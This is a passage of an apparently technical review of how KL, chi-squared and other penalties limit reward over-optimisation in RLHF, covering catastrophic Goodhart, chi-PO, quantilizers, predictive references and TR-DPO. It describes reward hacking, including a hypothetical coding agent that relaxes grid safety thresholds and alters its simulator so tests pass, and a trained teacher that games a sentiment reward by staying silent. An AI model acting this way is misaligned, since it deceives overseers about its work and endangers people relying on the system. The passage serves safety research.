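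One can construct such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. These responses then add at least about c to the average score. If the reference's probability of a score above t is F(t), the divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises. The table shows the divergence from adding at least about 10 points (c = 10) with a heavy tail and with an exponential one.

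| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL if F(t) = 1/t² (nats) | KL if F(t) = e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

The result also holds for language models, because a model can produce any distribution of complete responses if it gives each next token the right probability. So when true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but no more utility than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

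Aouad and colleagues' divergence limit applies to reward errors as well as to gains. If the error is normally distributed under the reference with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average under the trained policy is at most σ√(2·KL), which goes to zero as the divergence does. But the proof requires the average of exp(te) under the reference, where e is the error, to be finite for some positive t. If the error is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every positive t, and the proof gives no limit. For the same reason, if the reward is heavy-tailed, Z(x), the sum in the solution of the KL-regularised objective, is infinite, and the objective has no maximum however large β is.

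A real language model has a maximum response length, so it has a finite number of possible responses and their rewards are bounded. The reward distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one up to very large values, and this behavior is what matters in practice.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They worry more about training with a fixed limit on divergence. A policy can score higher within the limit by making its exploits more extreme, but it must then exploit less often or let the quality of its other responses fall. Once exploits provide most of the score, that loss of quality matters less to the score. This argument is informal, but it suggests that a fixed limit may not preserve any of the real improvement.

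The same problem can arise when responses are selected by score. Kwa and colleagues prove another theorem about responses whose scores exceed a threshold, a form of selection similar to best-of-n with large n. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of these responses approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises, because nearly all the highest scores come from extreme errors on responses of average quality.

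### When the error is light-tailed

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X and the utility V are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. At a given β, the policy therefore gains exactly as much utility as it would from a perfect reward, although it also spends some divergence on selecting lucky errors. (Strictly, this optimum exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.)

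Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also give an example where a weaker assumption, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, is not enough. Utility has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses exactly right when their utility is above 1 or below −1, and adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4 to all the others. An extremely high score almost always belongs to a response with utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because responses that are truly that good are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that average utility tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because responses with utility near 1 need slightly less noise to reach the threshold, but it still stops rising.

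Kwa and colleagues suspect that the true quality measured by Gao and colleagues declined because the reward model's error and utility were not independent. Training for features that the reward model overrates may also select features that people dislike.

### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for the random sequences was ambiguous because of an outlier, but one standard test was consistent with a light tail.

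Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also used an algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward for the same divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring responses.

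These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models, but they provide little evidence about rare errors like the one in the worked example. A sample of 16,000 responses has less than a 2% chance of including a response that occurs one time in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors, but they don't show whether the errors are independent of quality.

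### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence from the reference that the policy had reached. If the penalty had steered training away from reward errors, a penalised policy should have been better than an unpenalised one at the same divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping the run earlier would have done.

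The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues also report some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). They found that PPO's own limit on each update, which indirectly slows movement from the reference, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

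The experiment used one learned gold standard and one set of training settings, so it doesn't show that the penalty always works this way. If the penalty does, a developer could replace it with good evaluations and use them to decide when to stop training. A penalty would still be more convenient, because it would keep the policy near the chosen distance even if nobody stopped the run at the right moment.

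### What chi-squared divergence can guarantee

Limiting chi-squared divergence can limit the average error even when a few errors are very large. Write ρ for the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference's. An average over the trained policy's responses is then an average over the reference's responses weighted by ρ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[|e|] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\rho\,|e|] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\rho^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2]}$$

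Chi-squared divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² under the reference. Since ρ averages 1 under the reference, the average of ρ² is 1 + χ². In the worked example, this average rises from 1 to about 101. The average squared error under the reference is 1,000² divided by a million, or 1. The inequality therefore limits the trained policy's average error to √101, or about 10.05, and the actual average error is 10.

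Papers define the divergence differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the definition above, which gives a divergence of about 100 in the worked example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this by one half, which gives about 50. A developer who copies β from one definition to the other would get a penalty too strong or too weak by a factor of two.

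A chi-squared penalty also limits how much damage training can do. Suppose a policy maximises its average proxy reward minus βχ². The reference pays no penalty, so the trained policy must have gained at least βχ² in proxy reward to do as well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, errors can account for at most ε√χ² of this gain, where ε is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. The true gain is therefore at least

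$$\beta\chi^2 - \varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2} \ge -\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

With a chi-squared penalty, the policy can be at most ε²/4β worse than the reference, however the reward model's errors are arranged. A KL penalty gives no equivalent guarantee based only on the average squared error, because a policy can have a tiny KL divergence from the reference but a very large chi-squared divergence.

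However, ε can be impossible to measure. A developer who checked 10,000 responses from the reference would have a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million response and so estimating an error of zero. The bound also fails if the average squared error is infinite. For example, if the probability of an error above t falls like t^(−1.5), a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while even its chi-squared divergence goes to zero.

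### χPO

Huang and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to modify DPO. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(\rho) = \rho + \log \rho$$

and clips the difference between the two responses' values to a fixed range. The extra ρ comes from a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty, both with weight β. A pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that lets DPO do without a reward model. The added KL penalty prevents this.

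With a KL penalty alone, a response's probability can grow exponentially in its reward divided by β. With the mixed penalty, the growth is roughly linear once the response is more likely than under the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, training with a KL penalty could multiply a rare response's probability by up to about 22,000, compared with a maximum of around 10 with the mixed penalty.

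The earlier example of three responses shows the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. The reward model scores the responses 0, 1 and 4, and the last column again assumes that the third is really worth 0.

| Penalty | First response | Second response | Third response | True average if the scores are right | True average if the 4 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (no training) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
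| KL, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.39 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 3.72 | 0.07 |
| Mixed, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Mixed, β = 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 1.17 | 0.66 |

If the score is wrong, a KL penalty alone cannot raise the true average above 0.41 at any β, and both mixed policies do better. But the mixed penalty gives up most of a very high reward if the score is right, so it is the better choice only when there is real doubt about the scores of rare responses.

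### Coverage

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient, C, which is the average of ρ over the policy's own responses. This equals the average of ρ² over the reference's responses, so it is 1 for the reference and about 101 for the policy in the worked example. They assume that the data consist of n comparisons between responses drawn from the reference. For any policy π* that a developer might hope to match, χPO with a suitable β then falls short of its true reward by at most about

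$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, V_max is a limit on the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. Matching the policy in the worked example would take about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the reference.

This is a single-policy coverage guarantee, because the shortfall depends only on the coverage of π*. Guarantees for DPO and PPO generally depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, so a region without data can make the guarantee uninformative even when a good policy is well covered.

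Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. For n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear about once in 2,000 draws. The fourth response is worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model may then mistake the rare worthless response for the good one. If it does, a policy with only a KL penalty would give that worthless response 96% of the time at β = 0.05, while the mixed penalty would hold it to 0.5%. Raising β to about 0.145 brings the KL policy back to the safe response 94% of the time, so careful tuning helps a lot here. They also construct a harder case in which DPO does badly at every β.

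The guarantee is more useful for understanding which policies the data can support than for calculating numerical bounds. With rewards between 0 and 5, the factor e^(2R_max) is about 22,000. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. The best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and χPO. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

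| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO's performance collapsed with the weaker penalty, while χPO lost only a few points. But the same β restrains the policy more in χPO, and the χPO policies stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence, so comparisons at equal β are between policies that drifted by different amounts. At their best settings, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor tuning and long training, but it doesn't show that χPO outperforms DPO when both are well tuned.

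### Preferences that no reward can describe

The χPO guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for general preferences, where the aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning. They describe two situations in which the reference policy covers such a policy well, and show that any algorithm must do badly in at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has.

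Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and that people are evenly split between A and B. In one population, people prefer A to C and C to B, so only A is unbeaten. In another, they prefer B to C and C to A, so only B is unbeaten. Comparisons between A and B look the same in both populations, so a developer can't tell from them which response C would beat.

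This could not happen if preferences came from a single reward, because an even split between A and B would mean that they had equal rewards, so C would do equally well against both. Without a single reward, a developer needs data on possible challengers as well as on the winner. Huang and colleagues offer an iterative version of χPO for this setting, which works well if every policy has a strong opponent among the policies that the data cover.

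### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the reference. A reasonable proxy can still differ enormously from the true reward on behaviour that the reference rarely shows.

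Measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it contributes at most the square-root term in the formula.

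Best-of-n sampling illustrates the scope of this guarantee. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and if proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain in standard deviations is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
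| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | none | 0.63 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 | none | none |

The guarantee holds up to about 20 draws, or 2 nats, when the correlation is 0.8, and up to about 140 draws, or 4 nats, when it is 0.95. These are worst-case limits, and selection could continue to help well beyond them. The calculation also depends on knowing the true correlation, which a sample could overstate by missing rare errors.

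Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, including RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. In RLHF, the true reward fell from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs, so the 0.13 difference between the penalties is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

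The choice of what to penalize mattered much more in some of the other settings. One policy controlled insulin for simulated patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalizing changes in the policy's actions did no better than the reference, because slightly smaller doses at each step can lead to very different glucose levels over time. Penalizing changes in glucose levels and doses together improved the true reward by about a third, with either KL or chi-squared divergence.

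For a single response to a prompt, the two ways of measuring drift are equivalent. They can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation, because a small change in each action can lead to situations the reference policy never encounters. A low KL divergence at each step is then even weaker evidence of safety.

### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared belong to a family called f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the probability ratio over the reference's responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse the family as a whole. For suitable functions f, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by

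$$(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where f′ is the derivative of f and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For the usual KL penalty, the inverse of f′ is an exponential, which gives the familiar solution.

The choice of f-divergence makes a large difference when a rare response becomes common. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a divergence of 0.08 with the usual KL, about 0.01 with forward KL (which swaps the two policies), about 0.007 with Jensen–Shannon, and about 100 with chi-squared. Replacing the usual KL with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon could therefore weaken the protection against a rare, badly overrated response.

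Wu and colleagues study online training, where people compare new responses from the current policy in every round. They prove that if the true reward belongs to a known finite set, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T for every suitable choice of f in the divergence penalty. But they measure the shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty, so the result doesn't show which divergence leads to the best true reward.

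One of their algorithms adds a bonus for responses whose rewards are uncertain, whereas χPO is cautious about such responses. The bonus makes sense when new comparisons are being collected, because trying an overrated response reveals the mistake. With a fixed dataset, the mistake can remain in the policy, so caution makes more sense. A strict limit on how far the policy may move from its reference is therefore more valuable when nobody will judge its new responses.

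### Very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that there is more reason to limit optimisation as agents become more capable. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds to prevent them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would probably not be competent enough to make either change.

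Their main theorem concerns how much information a proxy reward r̂ must contain about the true reward r* for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold V†:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, where q is close to zero if optimising an arbitrary reward usually leads to an outcome of almost no value. The number p is the probability that an agent could bring about the most often achievable outcome if it tried. Because any particular outcome may be unachievable, the proxy must identify roughly 1/p safe alternatives.

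With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison's label supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number in the billions. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could really need millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate assumes that identifying a safe outcome is about as hard as describing an outcome in full, which would be true only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

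The theorem also assumes that you can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally achievable. If a group were as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent could almost always achieve some outcome in it, so p would be close to one and the required information could shrink to a few bits. The result is a serious warning about objectives that generalise poorly, but it doesn't establish how much information real objectives need.

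Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. They penalise KL divergence from a set of starting policies that use no information about the environment or the true reward. Unless all these policies are always equally good, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy and penalty strength to improve on them. They call this Goldilocks' Law. When optimisation is weak, the true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy, so even a poor proxy helps at first if the two are positively correlated. A developer can't use the theorem to choose a penalty strength or to tell whether a particular proxy would work.

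They mention regularisation towards a base policy and early stopping as practical ways to limit optimisation, but both also limit how useful the agent can become. They suggest updating the objective as people observe the agent's behaviour, which would reduce the need to specify everything in advance. Their starting policies are harmless largely because they are incompetent. A fine-tuned language model is already competent, so staying close to it is safe only if its behaviour is safe.

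## How good the reference policy is, and when to replace it

A KL penalty pulls a policy towards whatever the reference does, including its mistakes. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how good the reference is and on what the reference's probabilities mean.

### The reference as a prior

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Bayes' rule has the same form, multiplying the probabilities held before seeing evidence (the prior) by how well each possibility fits that evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior, or updated distribution. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the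 posterior among those the model can represent.

This reading justifies the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without a prior, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want this from a language model even if that response were the best. The reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly, two failures that look alike on a training chart.

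The penalty strength β sets how much the reward model's score r counts as evidence. Halving β squares exp(r/β), as if a second, independent reward model had given each response the same score as the first. A developer who halves β without such a second model therefore counts the first model's errors twice.

The prior matters through the odds between two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)} \, e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

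If the reference makes a good response 100 times too rare, correcting this takes a reward advantage of β log 100, or about 4.6β. That is 4.6 points at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 0.1. A strong penalty (a large β) therefore makes sense only if the reference's probabilities are a reasonable guide to which responses are good. A fine-tuned model's probabilities mostly reflect how often people wrote similar text, so a popular misconception can have a high probability.

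Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little help in choosing β and does not yet explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in Anthropic's RLHF experiments. If scores are normally distributed, an optimal policy's average score rises by σ√(2·KL), which would explain the pattern if training stayed close to the optimal policies for successively smaller β.

### Quantilizers

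Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another way to stay near a trusted distribution. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution. That distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

Write D(a) for the trusted distribution's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the action's harm, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/q. The limit on expected harm follows immediately:

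$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

The proof does not use the utility function, so the guarantee holds however badly someone has specified it.

If the response that the reference gives once in a million does 1,000 points of harm, its expected harm under the reference is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it at most once in 10,000, so the expected harm rises to at most 0.1. A policy that gives the response once in a hundred causes an expected harm of 10, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. The quantilizer's divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, because everything it does is 100 times as likely as under the reference.

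The policy with the much smaller KL divergence does at least 100 times as much harm, because a limit on the average log ratio still lets one rare response become 10,000 times as common. Limiting every probability ratio prevents this and also limits both KL and chi-squared divergence.

Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same kind of limit, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference, so it causes at most n times the reference's expected harm. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, a short online introduction, suggests building a quantilizer from a language model by estimating the score at the chosen percentile and discarding samples below it. The comment calls best-of-n simpler and almost as good. The table compares the two methods for normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ.

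| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Largest increase in any probability | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 100 times | 2.51σ |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 times | 2.67σ |
| KL-regularised optimum | 4.6 | unlimited | 3.03σ |

The quantilizer gives up about an eighth of the gain available at 4.6 nats in return for its guarantee. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A developer who knows only the trusted distribution's average harm can't rule out that all of it comes from the action whose probability rose most. So the best plan is to raise the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the limit and drop the other actions.

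### Where the harm guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true value into the stated reward and a hidden part. The harm guarantee requires that the hidden part is never positive. Suppose instead that half the trusted actions have a hidden value of +100 and the other half have −100. The trusted distribution's average hidden value is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only the bad half. Carey proves that if hidden values have no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted distribution exactly preserves any guarantee.

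Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A program that quantilized each token separately with q = 0.5 could make a particular 100-token response up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. To avoid this, the quantilizer would have to rank complete responses, or complete courses of action for an agent, and sampling enough of those can take a lot of computation.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In Hopper, for example, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned high stated rewards and low true ones on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But quantilization clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse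 than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, which was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The pinball data contained 380 recorded games, so the top 1% would be only about four games.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone could estimate their expected harm. It also warns that making a quantilizer more selective seems to improve its performance until it fails, perhaps suddenly. If the trusted distribution's expected harm is 1 point, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have an expected harm of up to 100 points.

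### Predicting a trusted agent

Developers of language models usually have a model trained to predict what people write, rather than a trusted person's exact probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small KL divergence from such a model guarantees much less than a small divergence from the people themselves.

Training a predictor minimises KL(trusted‖model), which is an average over what the trusted agent does. This loss increases sharply when the model gives low probability to something the agent really does, but hardly at all when the model gives a little probability to something the agent would never do. Suppose the trusted agent never takes a certain action and the model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(trusted‖model) is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time can match the model exactly and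 have no KL penalty, and one that takes it half the time has a penalty of only 1.6 nats. But both policies have an infinite KL divergence from the trusted agent.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem explains why even an ideal predictor leaves such openings. Their predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that describes the trusted agent can be modified to behave identically until some new event occurs and then pursue maximum reward. The two programs make the same predictions before the event, so the predictor can't use earlier data to distinguish them.

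If the modification adds b bits, the predictor must give the modified program at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the original. A policy that starts maximising reward after the event therefore has a total KL divergence of at most b log 2, or about 0.69b nats, however long it continues. With b = 100, the limit is about 69 nats. More training data makes simple new events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows extremely slowly. The amount of KL divergence that is safe to allow therefore barely grows with the data.

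No real computer could run this predictor, and a language model only loosely resembles it. Like Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the result shows that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but it doesn't show that training would find one. The argument also depends on near-maximal reward being dangerous and on the agent being capable enough to achieve it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would exploit a predictive model in this way. A policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens, and the base version of Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's. The same base model was the reference for the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive each student reply sounded to a small sentiment model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The architecture limited the policy's divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over the whole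 conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies then counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and empty turns were so short that many fitted into one conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher followed the same strategy less consistently.

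Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. The researchers trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain such repeated silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from the human conversations that the base model had learned to predict. Their doubt is plausible, but they did not measure how often such silence occurs. The experiment used an unusually poor reward, which gave half marks for silence. It is good evidence that training can find a simple, unwanted pattern and amplify it with little KL divergence from the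 base model. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it did not test the theory's claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple.

When developers report drift, total divergence over a whole response or conversation is more informative than the average per token. A total of 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20.

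### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual predictor with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted agent and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the pessimistic predictor assigns 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of requesting help from a person.

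If the set contains a correct model of the trusted agent, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action more probability than the agent would. A policy's KL divergence from the agent is then no larger than its KL divergence from the predictor, so limiting its divergence from the predictor also limits its divergence from the agent. If the agent would never take an action, the predictor gives that action zero probability, and a policy that might take it incurs an infinite penalty.

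The proposal shows what a safer reference would have to do, but nobody knows how to compute this predictor for a realistic language model. An obvious approximation would be to train several models and take the lowest probability, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. Another drawback is that the predictor needs human help. They cite a proof that requests for help become rarer over time, but a person might still have to answer quickly in an unfamiliar situation.

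### References that are too narrow

A reference can also be too confident and give almost no probability to good alternatives. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robots. The references were neural networks trained to imitate a small number of expert demonstrations. For each situation, a network predicted a normal distribution of actions. The variance of that distribution collapsed towards zero in situations unlike the demonstrations, where the network should have been least certain.

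For normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where μ and μ₀ are the average actions of the policy and the reference, and σ₀² is the reference's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats with a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats with a variance of 0.001. The penalty can then overwhelm the reward and force the policy to copy the reference in exactly the situations where the reference knows least.

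To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference policy's average actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the size of the training updates exploded. Training became unstable, and the trained policy's returns fell or stopped improving.

To keep the reference policy from becoming overconfident away from its demonstrations, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, they compared references with different variances but the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained with neural-network variances reached success rates of at most 20% and later deteriorated, even though those variances had a minimum of about 0.01. Policies trained with the Gaussian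 process's variance succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose outputs are sequences of tokens, but a fine-tuned language model can also be overconfident about responses unlike its demonstrations.

Rudner and colleagues want the reference to allow many actions in unfamiliar situations, while Cohen and colleagues want it to allow few. They disagree because their rewards differ. Rudner and colleagues' robots received a reward for actually completing the task, so exploring was useful. Cohen and colleagues assume a flawed reward that a capable agent will exploit. How many actions a reference should allow in unfamiliar situations therefore depends on how far the reward can be trusted there.

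### Updating the reference during training

If a fixed reference is holding the policy back, a developer can replace it during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, do this in a version of DPO called TR-DPO, where TR stands for "trust region". A soft update blends the two models' weights after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

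Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and α controls how quickly the reference follows them. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues designed these updates to reduce over-optimisation. As the policy separates the two responses in each pair more clearly, the DPO loss flattens. They think this makes it hard to reverse any shift of probability towards responses that nobody compared. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the log ratios to zero and makes the loss steeper again. In a toy problem they ran 100 times, both kinds of update reduced the probability of sequences outside the training data.

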